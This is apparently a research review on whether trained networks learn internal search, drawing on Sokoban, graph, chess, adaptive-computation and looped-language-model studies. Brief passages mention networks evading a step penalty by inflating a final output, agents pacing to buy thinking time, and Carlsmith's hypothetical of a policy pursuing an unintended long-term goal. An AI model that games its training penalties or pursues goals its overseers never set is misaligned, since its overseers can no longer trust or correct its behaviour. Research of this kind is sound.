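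Minimizing Jacot's measure guarantees only that the circuit's size is at most about the square of the smallest circuit's size, ignoring constants. If the smallest circuit for the ten-by-ten maze had 49,500 gates, like the breadth-first circuit described earlier, the guarantee would allow about 2.5 billion. Part of the proof counts gates in a way that favors wide, shallow circuits. Under that count, the breadth-first circuit, which has 396 levels, has a size about 20 times its actual number of gates. Jacot thinks this preference for shallow circuits is probably an artifact of the proof, so it is only weak evidence that training penalizes depth.

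Jacot's measure also depends on smoothness, or how little the output changes when the input changes slightly. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold takes few gates but isn't smooth. A planner that compares two routes switches its choice when their scores go from 5.00 and 5.01 to 5.02 and 5.01. A heuristic policy with the same behavior would switch just as abruptly, so the smoothness of the final function doesn't distinguish them. But Jacot suggests that his measure also controls the smoothness of the steps inside the network, where a planner makes many more such comparisons than a heuristic policy does. If he is right, training could disfavor search for a reason unrelated to its description length or running time.

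### Whether gradient descent can reach a search algorithm

Simplicity priors and speed priors both rank finished networks, but gradient descent has to reach a network in small steps, and part of a search algorithm may be useless on its own. Weight sharing also matters here.

In the convolutional network, the twentieth round of marking helps only in mazes whose exit is at least 20 steps away, and only if the first 19 rounds already work. If the exits are evenly spread over distances from one to 30, each additional round lets the network solve about 3% more mazes, so it can learn the full search gradually. If every exit is 30 steps away, performance doesn't improve until all 30 rounds work. In the recurrent network, every round uses and trains the same weights, and any improvement to them helps at all distances.

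The difference could be large. If each copy had a 90% chance of forming, independently of the others, all 30 would form only about 4% of the time, while a recurrent network would need just one. The true probabilities are unknown, and the copies surely don't form independently, since a working early round makes the next one easier to learn. Still, needing many copies can only make search harder to learn.

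Heuristics that form early can also slow the development of search. Suppose a complete planner would lower the loss by 0.1 nats per move, but turning rules have already lowered it by 0.09. A partly built planner can then lower the loss by at most another 0.01, so the gradient toward it is weaker than it would have been at the start. In the Bayesian calculation, the planner still has a higher posterior probability if the final network is better or simpler. The order in which the parts form doesn't affect that calculation, but it can affect which network gradient descent finds.

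There is evidence that training can replace one solution with a simpler one even when both fit the training data. Musat describes grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much longer training on the same examples, starts to get new ones right. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, can produce this effect by itself, because it keeps pushing the weights toward smaller values when many settings fit the data equally well. In small synthetic tasks, such as addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, weight decay has led networks to simple and effective representations. But going from a set of good heuristics to a working planner may be a much larger change than abandoning a memorized solution.

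There is no general guarantee that gradient descent finds the smallest circuit that fits some data. Jacot notes that no known method for finding it is much faster than trying all the possibilities, so it would be surprising if gradient descent always succeeded. He is more hopeful about functions that are hard to approximate. He showed that the problem becomes nearly convex (bowl-shaped) for these functions, which could make it possible to prove that gradient descent finds an approximate solution, but he leaves that proof to future work.

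Carlsmith gives an example of how a prediction can go wrong if it ignores the path training takes. If training selected very strongly for simple goals, and the simplest long-term goal for a policy with a detailed world model happened to be maximizing hydrogen, then a policy trained to collect gold coins could end up pursuing hydrogen, even if hydrogen never mattered in training. Carlsmith is skeptical of such predictions, partly because he suspects that the path matters. The same doubt applies to predicting that a policy will use search because search has a short description.

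## Evidence from networks trained on mazes, puzzles and chess

Researchers have trained networks on games and puzzles that reward planning, and have looked for search inside some of these networks. Experimenters can change three things on which the theoretical accounts differ: the number of layers, whether the network reuses its weights across computation steps, and how varied the training instances are.

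| Account | More layers | Weights reused across steps | More varied instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for short programs | Little change | More search | More search |
| Linear charge on running time | Little change | Little change | More search only if it gains more than it costs |
| Hard cap on computation | Longer searches become possible | No change, unless reuse adds steps | No change |
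| Competition for capacity (Vendrov) | More room for search, but also for better heuristics | Possibly more search | More search if the instances have little in common |

The first row reflects the bits needed to unroll a loop or to store answers for many instances. Extra layers don't shorten any program, but they let a longer search finish under a cap. Levin cost has no row because its predictions hardly differ from those in the first row. The accounts can also be true together, since training may prefer short programs among those that fit within the network's layers. One result can therefore support two rows.

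### Sokoban networks that repeat their layers

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play Sokoban on 10×10 levels with four boxes. A wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so a player has to think ahead. The networks learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to reward and provides neither a model of the game nor a search procedure.

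Their main design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is a stack of convolutional layers with memory. The network runs the stack several times before each move. DRC(3,3) runs its three layers three times, so it does nine layers of computation in sequence with three sets of weights. It also keeps its memory from one move to the next.

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of levels it hadn't seen. A ResNet, a deep network with no memory, solved 96%, and a design built to simulate future moves solved 84%. DRC(3,3) had a much larger lead after 20 million steps, when it solved 80%, the ResNet solved 14% and the simulating design solved 21%.

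Guez and colleagues also compared three ways of arranging nine layers of computation per move. DRC(1,9), which runs a single layer nine times, was less effective than DRC(3,3), which runs three layers three times each. DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once each, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but reached a similar final score. On a harder set of levels, DRC(9,1) eventually solved 94%, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3).

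So reusing some weights seems to have sped up learning, but separate weights did at least as well in the end. This would be expected if a preference for short programs matters most while there is little training data. A simpler explanation is that nine sets of weights can hold more knowledge of the game than three. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, retrained these networks and published parameter counts that imply about 149,000 weights per layer, or about 1.3 million in the layers of DRC(9,1) and 450,000 in those of DRC(3,3).

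Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing weight sharing, but it doesn't include a network without shared weights. DRC(9,1) still reuses all its weights from one move to the next, and its memory lets it continue a computation through a whole level. Guez and colleagues compared the arrangements by how many levels they solved, which doesn't show how much each one searched.

The experiments also varied the number of training levels, using 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000. After training on 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For DRC(1,1), which runs one layer once per move, the gap was 33.5 points. DRC(1,1) has about 300,000 fewer weights, so it should have overfitted less if overfitting depended on the number of weights. But it also does only about a third as much computation. A network that can't compute much before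 each move may have to rely more on what it remembers about particular levels, which would support the account based on a cap on computation. DRC(3,3) also coped better with levels that had seven boxes instead of four. Its success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for DRC(1,1).

The results are less informative about the effect of variety in the training levels. Networks trained on 1,000 levels did worse, even on those levels, than networks trained on larger sets. Guez and colleagues thought this was because a large set contains easier levels that prepare a network for harder ones. Adding levels therefore makes memorization harder but also makes the game easier to learn, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

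### What the Sokoban networks compute

Guez and colleagues tested whether trained networks could use extra time by making them do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The DRC networks then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, but a simpler recurrent network without convolutions didn't improve. When Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test in 2024, six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. On levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

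The network also learned to gain extra computing time by walking in a circle near the start of some levels, without touching a box. Running the network for six steps before its first move removed about 75% of these early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues then trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these versions stood still instead of making many of the circles.

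The network lost 0.1 points per step and earned ten for finishing a level, so the training reward already included a linear penalty on thinking time. Ignoring the smaller rewards for placing boxes, walking in a circle for three steps is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than three percentage points. The small penalty therefore still allowed the network to compute for longer, but made it do so mostly where a mistake would lose many points.

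To find out whether the extra time went into planning, Bush and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction in which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions form a map of the network's intended route. When the researchers gave the network five thinking steps, the map predicted its later moves more accurately.

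To test whether the network used this map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, and edited the activations to favor the long one. The player took the longer route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited, and the network pushed a box along a longer route in 56% to 81%. Edits in random directions succeeded in at most 34% of cases on average. They also examined the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and found that it reliably benefited from thinking time only once the probes could decode these plans well.

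The plans appeared to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several routes growing at once. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues traced much of this process to the network's weights:

1. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one value per square. In 59 of them, a high value on a square means that a box or the player will leave it in a particular direction, or in one of a few directions.
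2. The first layers mark a few squares next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
3. On each pass, small blocks of weights extend these marks along a path by a few squares.
4. A path that runs into a wall picks up a negative value. The same blocks of weights carry that value back along the path and erase it, so another path can take its place.
5. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

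Erasing the information that the 59 path channels stored from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

This is a parallel spreading search, much like the breadth-first policy. It meets most of the structural definition of explicit search because the network builds several candidate routes and picks one by comparing values. The search also includes heuristics. The blocks that continue a path straight are stronger than those that turn a corner, so the network turns only when it can't go straight.

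Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network is a mesa-optimizer, but its objective is less explicit than that term suggests. Its preference for short routes comes from the timing of the search and isn't part of the score it uses to compare them. Training penalized every step, but the values on a path don't fall as the path gets longer. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to get the network to choose the longer of two routes.

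Their 2024 work had instead concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. They had looked for a separate estimate of each plan's value and found none, and the thinking time a level needed didn't correlate with the number of positions A* examined on it. The later work found scores in the path values themselves, where a search for a separate number could easily miss them. The A* result still counts against a step-by-step search like A*, but there is little reason to expect a search that extends all its paths at once to follow A*'s count.

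The network reuses its weights, but its search is still limited. In levels where the player has to push boxes along a zigzag corridor, a version that Taufeeque and colleagues adapted for larger boards solved every size up to 15×15. It failed at 16×16 however long it ran, so running time can't be the limit. The 2025 analysis suggests that long paths fade before they are complete, since multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let the network solve a 40×40 level. The network had learned a loop strong enough for the 10×10 boards it trained on, which is less general than the short program that a simplicity prior would favor.

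The ResNet is the best evidence that a network can plan without reusing its weights across steps. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 version had 3.07 million weights, compared with 1.29 million for DRC(3,3). A probe predicted the future directions of boxes with an F1 score of 84.5% (100% means no missed or false predictions), compared with 86.4% for DRC(3,3) on different levels. The ResNet's plan improved through its early and middle layers, and the network computed it from scratch before every move. However, the ResNet solved only 59.4% of medium levels, while DRC(3,3) solved 76.6%. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet.

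### Transformers that search graphs

A maze is a kind of graph, with squares as points and steps as links. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to take a list of one-way links, a start and a goal, and name the next point on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by look-ahead, roughly the number of steps a model has to trace before it can tell the right path from the wrong ones.

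Six-layer models were trained on 883 million examples from one of three sources. The first generated random graphs, where the look-ahead is usually one or two steps. The second arranged the links as spokes around the start. The third, called balanced, made every look-ahead up to 20 steps equally common and removed shortcuts that would let a model guess the answer.

The model trained on random graphs did badly even at a look-ahead of five, although it had seen some examples of that length. The model trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on all three kinds of graph. Each source could generate a practically unlimited number of different graphs, so the number of instances can't explain the difference. The difference depended on whether rules of thumb worked on most of the graphs. In Hubinger and colleagues' model of diversity, a million random graphs may amount to only a few different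 situations.

Saparov and colleagues then traced which parts of the successful model's computation affected its answers. For each point, the model stored a set of points reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets. If point 3 is reachable from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, the next layer can record that point 5 is reachable from point 1. The sets can double in size at each layer, so six layers could in theory cover 64 points. This method resembles the repeated-squaring circuit for mazes. Like the Sokoban network, the transformer spreads information in parallel without listing complete plans.

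The models often merged smaller sets than they could have, because they had more layers than the task needed. A model trained on look-aheads of up to 12 steps could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer. If training penalized the number of layers a computation used, one would expect larger merges. The smaller merges fit better with a hard cap on layers, since a cap doesn't reward finishing early.

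The share of eight-layer models that learned the training task fell toward zero as graphs grew, with 14 random initializations tested for each graph size. Making the models larger didn't help on graphs with 31 vertices. These tests don't settle what extra layers do, because the first kept the number of layers fixed and the second focused on the size of the models' internal vectors.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which points are connected in any graph whose diameter, the longest distance between two connected points, is at most 3^L, or 27 steps for three layers. They also showed that training graphs within this limit steer training toward the general algorithm, while larger-diameter graphs steer it toward a heuristic that counts how many links each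 point has. In their experiments, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact algorithm when the training graphs were kept within the limit.

This is the clearest support for the prediction that more layers allow more search. If most graphs in a data set have a diameter of 60, a three-layer model should learn the heuristic and a four-layer model, which can handle diameters up to 81, should learn the algorithm. It also means that instances too hard for the network to compute favor heuristics over search, even if a short program could solve them all given more time.

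But a model may succeed at such a task without searching. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports nearly perfect accuracy on grid graphs, but poor results on new examples of graphs made of separate chains. The paper attributes this to the model's ability to place a grid's points in a low-dimensional space and use their positions to predict whether a path exists. If so, the model's method on grids is closer to an amortized heuristic than to search.

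Saparov and colleagues also trained transformers to continue a depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails and then backs up. The models worked in steps, reusing the same weights for each step. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but models had more trouble learning the task on larger graphs. Larger models learned from fewer examples but needed more computation overall. Reusing weights removed the need for extra layers, as the unrolled-loop argument predicts, but did not make search easy to learn.

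### Chess without a search tree

In chess, engineers can compare the same network with and without a hand-written search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tried to replace the search with training. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from ten million human games, then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict those estimates. The 15.3 billion estimates would take one processor about 8,864 days to compute.

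The program scores every legal move with the transformer and picks the one with the highest score. Ruoss and colleagues call this playing without explicit search. Under the structural definition, comparing about 30 moves is a very shallow search that engineers added. The program never considers the opponent's replies.

| Program | Search tree when playing | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
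| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

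The largest transformer played at grandmaster level, with a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on the website Lichess. It can't have done this by memorizing positions, because almost every game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in that data. Training can therefore turn a large amount of search into rules that work on new positions.

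Learned rules don't fully replace search in chess. The transformer rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had labeled its data, so it would score only about 9% against it. Making the transformer 30 times larger added 274 points, while adding a search tree of 400 simulations added 478 points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's. These programs differ in training and design, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that run-time search still adds a lot to even a strong set of learned rules.

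These ratings don't show whether the transformer uses only heuristics or has learned to look ahead within its 16 layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines this question in a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. The network proposes a move in a single pass, without the engine's search tree.

Jenner and colleagues chose chess puzzles with a single best line that are hard to solve without considering later moves. They then changed the network's activations for one square at a time and measured the effect on its choice of move. The effect was unusually large for squares where a piece would land later in the solution. Disabling particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between squares, provided further evidence of look-ahead. They concluded that some kind of look-ahead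 plays an important role in many tactically complex positions.

Jenner et al. (2024) followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) extended their work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found evidence that the network does consider several lines. It could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but how it did so depended heavily on the position.

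Heuristics can also override look-ahead in the same network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied puzzles that the network solves partway through its layers and then "forgets", playing a different move. The paper repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles to see whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. It attributes the wrong moves to learned priors that override the look-ahead.

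The Leela results support the prediction that varied tasks can produce some search even in a network that doesn't repeat its layers, but they don't show how much. Jenner and colleagues selected positions where look-ahead was likely, and they noted that they didn't know how the network combines it with simple heuristics in other positions. The findings so far are all consistent with a network that looks ahead in a few sharp positions and otherwise relies on heuristics. Such a network would also fit Vendrov's account, since it would use its limited computation for look-ahead only where heuristics aren't enough.

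### Varying one thing at a time

The Sokoban, graph and chess results show that training can produce search, but they give little evidence about why. DRC(3,3) and the ResNet it is compared with differ in number of weights, layer width and memory, as well as in weight reuse. No experiment varies a simplicity prior or a speed prior while holding everything else fixed.

Probes add another uncertainty, because they can find information that a network doesn't use. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 probe for the player's future direction had an F1 score of 72.3%. But changing the activations along the probe's direction produced the intended move in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% if any other move counted as a success. When they edited the channels for the player's movement directly in 2025, the success rate rose to 53.2%. A probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence of planning until someone has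 edited the activations it reads and checked the result.

Mazes, Sokoban and chess all reward looking ahead, and Jenner and colleagues acknowledged that chess may do so unusually strongly. Finding search in networks trained on these tasks therefore doesn't show how common it is in networks trained on other tasks, such as steering a car.

A better test would train one kind of network on one task with a fixed computing budget, and vary weight sharing and instance diversity separately. The task could be finding the shortest route through mazes with loops, where dead-end filling doesn't work and the network has to choose between routes. Every network would have 32 rounds of convolution with the same width, and every exit would be within 30 steps of the entrance. The networks should learn from correct routes instead of rewards, to avoid the problem that Guez and colleagues had with small sets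 of levels.

The experimenter could vary weight sharing by giving each round its own weights and penalizing differences between them. With no penalty, the network has 32 independent rounds, and with a very large penalty, it repeats a single round 32 times. The number of operations is the same at every setting, so the penalty changes the preference for short programs without changing the cap on computation.

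The experiment would vary the diversity of the training mazes in two ways, because more mazes don't necessarily mean more different situations. It would use four training set sizes, from 1,000 to a million mazes, and generate the mazes with either one method or 20. Testing each combination with five penalty strengths and five random starts would take 200 training runs.

The accounts make different predictions about how these settings interact. In the earlier example, one round of breadth-first marking took 16 weights. A network with 32 separate rounds would need 512 weights for it, which cost up to 256 × ln n nats after n mazes, compared with up to 8 × ln n for a single repeated round. The difference is up to

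248 × ln n nats.

With 1,000 mazes that is about 1,700 nats, or 1.7 per maze. With a million it is about 3,400 nats, or 0.0034 per maze. If weight sharing favors search because it shortens the program, its effect should be large for small training sets and nearly disappear for large ones.

If networks with separate rounds still learned turning rules after a million mazes, a simplicity prior would be a poor explanation. Gradient descent might be unable to build 30 working rounds in small steps. To check this, an experimenter could take a network that had learned to search with shared weights, remove the penalty and keep training it. If it kept searching, the difficulty would be in learning to search in the first place, whereas a drift toward turning rules would suggest that training favors them.

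Accuracy on new mazes wouldn't be enough to identify search, for the reasons given at the start. A better test would be to disable the last ten rounds. A search that spreads from the entrance should then fail mainly on long routes, while a policy based on local rules should fail about equally on short and long ones. The experimenter could also edit the activations for one of two possible routes, as Bush and colleagues did, and check whether the network switches to the other.

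Because every network in this design does the same amount of computation, the experiment would test simplicity priors but not speed priors. Testing a speed prior would require a network that can stop early and is penalized less when it does.

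## Networks that decide how long to compute

A network with a fixed number of layers does the same arithmetic on every input, so training can't reward it for stopping early. If the network can vary how long it computes, engineers can penalize each step, and it can reuse one set of weights for as many steps as a problem needs. The breadth-first policy could then use the same 16 weights to run five rounds of marking for a short route and 500 for a long one. Reusing weights saves the bits that search would need for separate layers, but the step penalty adds a pressure against long computation that a fixed network doesn't have. Whether this makes search more or less likely depends on the size and form of the penalty.

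### Learning when to stop

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a network repeat its computation on each input before it answers. After every step, an extra unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. Its answer is a weighted average of the answers from all the steps. The numbers serve as the weights, except that the last step gets the remainder R that brings the total to 1. If the network takes N steps, training minimizes

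task loss + τ × (N + R),

where τ sets the price of a step. This is a linear charge on running time.

Because the network's output is a weighted average over its steps, the network can evade a penalty on the expected number of steps. When Graves used this penalty, networks learned to give nearly all the weight to the first step, keep computing, and make the last step's output very large. For example, if the first step has a weight of 0.98 and the tenth has 0.02, the expected number of steps is 1.18, although the network runs ten. If the tenth output is 1,000 times as large as the first, it still dominates the average. Sharing parameters between steps doesn't prevent this, because the network can keep count of its steps in its memory. With a penalty of N + R, the same strategy no longer lowers the penalty, which is 10.02 in this example.

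One of Graves's tasks comes close to testing whether a network stores answers or computes them. Each input gives a pair of bits and a list of up to ten logic gates, such as AND or XOR, which the network has to apply in order, starting from those bits. Networks with the smallest penalties mostly took five or six steps, about the average number of gates, and made almost no errors. Networks with large penalties took one step, and their errors rose abruptly beyond five gates. There are 100,000 possible sequences of five gates and ten billion of ten, and Graves suggested that five might be the longest chain a network can learn as a single operation.

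The time penalty had a different effect on addition. Every network that could vary its number of steps solved the task, and those with the largest penalties learned from fewer examples and took about one step per digit, as an efficient method would. A time penalty can therefore lead a network to replace computation with stored rules or to compute more efficiently. Neither task requires comparing candidates, so the results are about repeated computation in general, not search.

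A step penalty in the training loss also applies to every training example, so it has much more effect than the same penalty in a prior. Suppose a stored rule takes 100 effective parameters and saves one step on each input. By the formula from singular learning theory, the rule adds 50 × ln n nats of description length after n examples. Without the rule, the extra step adds 0.001 × n nats to the total loss at τ = 0.001. The two are equal at about 670,000 examples, and after a million the step adds 1,000 nats and the rule 690. With more data, description length matters less relative to accuracy, but the step penalty keeps the same weight. A long training run with such a penalty should therefore behave more like a speed prior than a simplicity prior.

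Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, dealt with the averaging problem by scoring each step's answer separately. If pₙ is the probability of stopping at step n, training minimizes

Σ pₙ × (loss of the answer at step n) + β × KL(p ‖ geometric prior),

where KL measures how far the network's stopping probabilities are from a prior chosen by the engineers. Enlarging a later output no longer helps, because that output is never mixed with the others.

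The geometric prior makes each step less likely than the one before by a fixed factor. If the prior's average is ten steps, the factor is 0.9, and running 200 steps instead of 100 adds 10.5 nats to the KL term before it is multiplied by β. A logarithmic penalty like Levin cost would add only 0.7. But the KL term also penalizes a network that always stops immediately. Banino and colleagues intended this because they wanted networks to try different running times and doubted that simply minimizing steps was a good objective.

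On a task that asks whether a list contains an odd number of ones, a network with a ten-step prior learned to use about three steps. After training on lists with up to 48 elements, it was almost perfect on lists of 49 to 96 and took about five steps. Graves's method stayed at chance on the longer lists. The network had thus learned a loop that it could run for longer, rather than a table of answers for short lists.

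### Looped language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to language models. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Ouro models, which pass each token through the same stack of layers up to four times. With 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, they matched ordinary transformers of 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. Looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but looping made the models much better at combining facts. In the earlier sum of a policy's parts, looping would shorten the planner but not the world model.

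A learned gate determines when each token leaves the loop. Without correction, the gate learns to use every loop, because later loops usually predict better, and favoring them gives them more training, which improves them further. Zhu and colleagues corrected this with a uniform prior over exit points, chosen specifically to avoid a general preference for less computation. This stage of training therefore has a cap of four loops and no speed prior below it.

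They then froze the language model and trained only the gate, with a target that favors another loop if the last one lowered the loss by more than 0.005 nats. This acts as a penalty proportional to the number of loops, but it affects only when the model stops. It can't push the model to replace a long computation with a stored rule, because the weights that would store the rule are frozen. The penalty is also weak, since the target probability of continuing is still about 44% when a loop brings no improvement.

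*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) questions whether the gate responds to difficulty. It found that most tokens leave Ouro's loop after two or three passes, depending on the threshold, and that neighboring tokens tend to leave at similar depths.

A gate's predictions can also differ from the computation a model uses. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and a cap of eight loops. Heads trained on an average over all loops, much as in Graves's method, predicted that tokens needed fewer than four loops. Under the usual rule, which stops a token when its stopping probabilities add up to 90%, tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9 loops. In one example, the predicted average is 3.7 loops, but 18% of the probability is on the eighth loop, so the total can't reach 90% before then.

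Scoring each loop separately, as PonderNet does, fixed this only with a strong prior toward early stopping. A model with 370 million parameters then ran 2.8 loops per token. But training penalizes the gate for average computing time, while servers process many texts together and a batch runs until its slowest token stops, so with 32 texts each pass took 4.4 loops. If each token had an independent 5% chance of needing all eight loops, 81% of such batches would run all eight. Wu and colleagues found that Ouro's tokens skipped about a tenth of their loops at a setting that preserved quality, while batches of 32 skipped only about 1%.

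The penalty on computation is hard to set correctly even for a single token. *RecurTrace* (2026) reports that in a pretrained model converted to loop, a penalty on extra loops stopped the computation too early, while a rule based on the model's confidence stopped it too late. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that, on binary addition, PonderNet's method often settled on nearly the same number of steps for every input. Training the stopping rule by reinforcement learning was more stable.

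None of this shows that looped models search. Extra loops can help a great deal. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that kept improving on reasoning benchmarks until it used as much computation as a model with 50 billion. But *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined Huginn's internals on arithmetic problems and found little evidence of organized intermediate reasoning, although it didn't rule it out. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that each loop repeats the stages of an entire ordinary transformer and that many models end up cycling through the same internal states. This cycling is at most weak evidence against search, because a breadth-first search also stops changing once it has marked every square it can reach.

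### Search in hidden states and search in text

Reasoning language models loop by writing out intermediate steps before answering. A model that writes down a possible solution, finds an error, and goes back to try another is doing explicit search under the structural definition, if the text reflects how it reaches its answer. A search inside one forward pass instead compares candidates in the network's activations.

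A transformer can search partly within its layers and partly in the text it writes. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) analyzes transformers that write out a depth-first search through a graph, including the steps back from dead ends. Two layers are enough to do this efficiently, and each further layer doubles the distance that the network can look ahead before writing its next move. If that distance starts at one step, four more layers extend it to 16, so the network can avoid wrong turns within 16 steps of the goal instead of writing them out and backing up. The construction is exact, but trained models seem to search approximately, using heuristics.

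Latent reasoning models keep the loop but don't put each step into words. Coconut, one such method, feeds the network's internal state back in as the next input at each reasoning step. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that choosing a word discards everything else in that state, including other plausible next steps. Coconut's developers suggested that keeping the state lets the model explore several paths at once, as a breadth-first search does.

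*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tested whether two kinds of latent reasoning model need their latent steps by cutting the reasoning short. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps. Models that reasoned in text needed 47% to 98% of their written reasoning to reach stable answers. One of the puzzle sets, ProsQA, is supposed to require search because it contains many misleading paths. A small Coconut model solved 98% of the ProsQA puzzles, compared with 76% for a model that answered immediately.

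That comparison mixed the effect of latent steps with the effect of training, because only the Coconut model had learned from worked solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained individual models that could answer immediately, with latent steps or with written reasoning. Answering immediately was then as accurate as Coconut's latent steps on both sets of puzzles. Training on written solutions had apparently built the necessary computation into a single pass, either as heuristics or as a search done while the network reads the puzzle. The test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, but it shows that the extra run-time steps weren't doing the search. Arithmetic problems did require latent steps, and written reasoning was usually more accurate on them, in one case by 29 percentage points.

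### Charging for written reasoning

Several groups have trained reasoning models with an explicit penalty for length. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small models that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and tested them on four sets of competition mathematics problems. The simplest penalty treated any answer over a length limit as wrong, which is a hard compute budget. Their own method instead gave correct answers a bonus if they stayed below a target length. A refined version adjusted the target during training and set it higher for harder problems.

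| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average tokens | Average accuracy | Accuracy on AIME, the hardest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,177 | 56.9% | 28.9% |
| Cutoff at 8,192 tokens | 2,915 | 55.3% | 24.8% |
| Cutoff at 4,096 tokens | 1,646 | 49.4% | 19.2% |
| Bonus below a fixed target | 4,509 | 60.2% | 31.5% |
| Bonus below an adjustable target | 3,520 | 60.3% | 34.2% |

With the adjustable target, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote 60% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.4%. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained with a variant of this method, wrote 38% fewer tokens and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. Some of the gains may come from the extra training, which the original models didn't receive, rather than from the shorter answers.

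Liu and colleagues also used another language model to label the behaviors in the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to AIME problems. Backtracking fell from over 30% of the labeled behaviors to just above 10%, while the shares for checking results, going through possibilities one by one and setting subgoals stayed about the same or rose slightly. Average answers also shrank to about a third of their original length. If the number of behaviors shrank in proportion, the average answer contained roughly 90% fewer instances of backtracking and about two-thirds fewer instances of any behavior whose share held steady.

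The model therefore wrote out much less search and still solved slightly more problems. Much of the backtracking was probably wasted, since the original model rechecked itself repeatedly even when asked for 1 + 1. But the labels can't show whether the remaining search was better directed, whether learned rules replaced the missing search, or whether some of the missing search moved into the forward pass, where a length penalty doesn't apply.

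The form of the charge affects which problems a model gives up on. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) considers a reward of accuracy minus λ per token. Training then favors the length at which one more token raises accuracy by exactly λ, which is always short of the best accuracy. As an invented example, suppose that the chance of a correct answer after L tokens is

0.9 × (1 − e^(−L/1,000))

and that the penalty is one percentage point per 100 tokens. The best length is about 2,200 tokens, with an accuracy of 80%. On a harder problem where reasoning pays off ten times more slowly, even the first token gains less than it costs, so the best policy is to guess immediately.

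A logarithmic penalty wouldn't have this effect. With a penalty of about 3.5 points for each doubling of length, the best lengths in the same example are about 4,400 tokens for the easier problem and 44,000 for the harder one, with 89% accuracy on both. So a logarithmic penalty, like the one in Levin cost, is better than a linear one for getting a model to search longer on hard problems.

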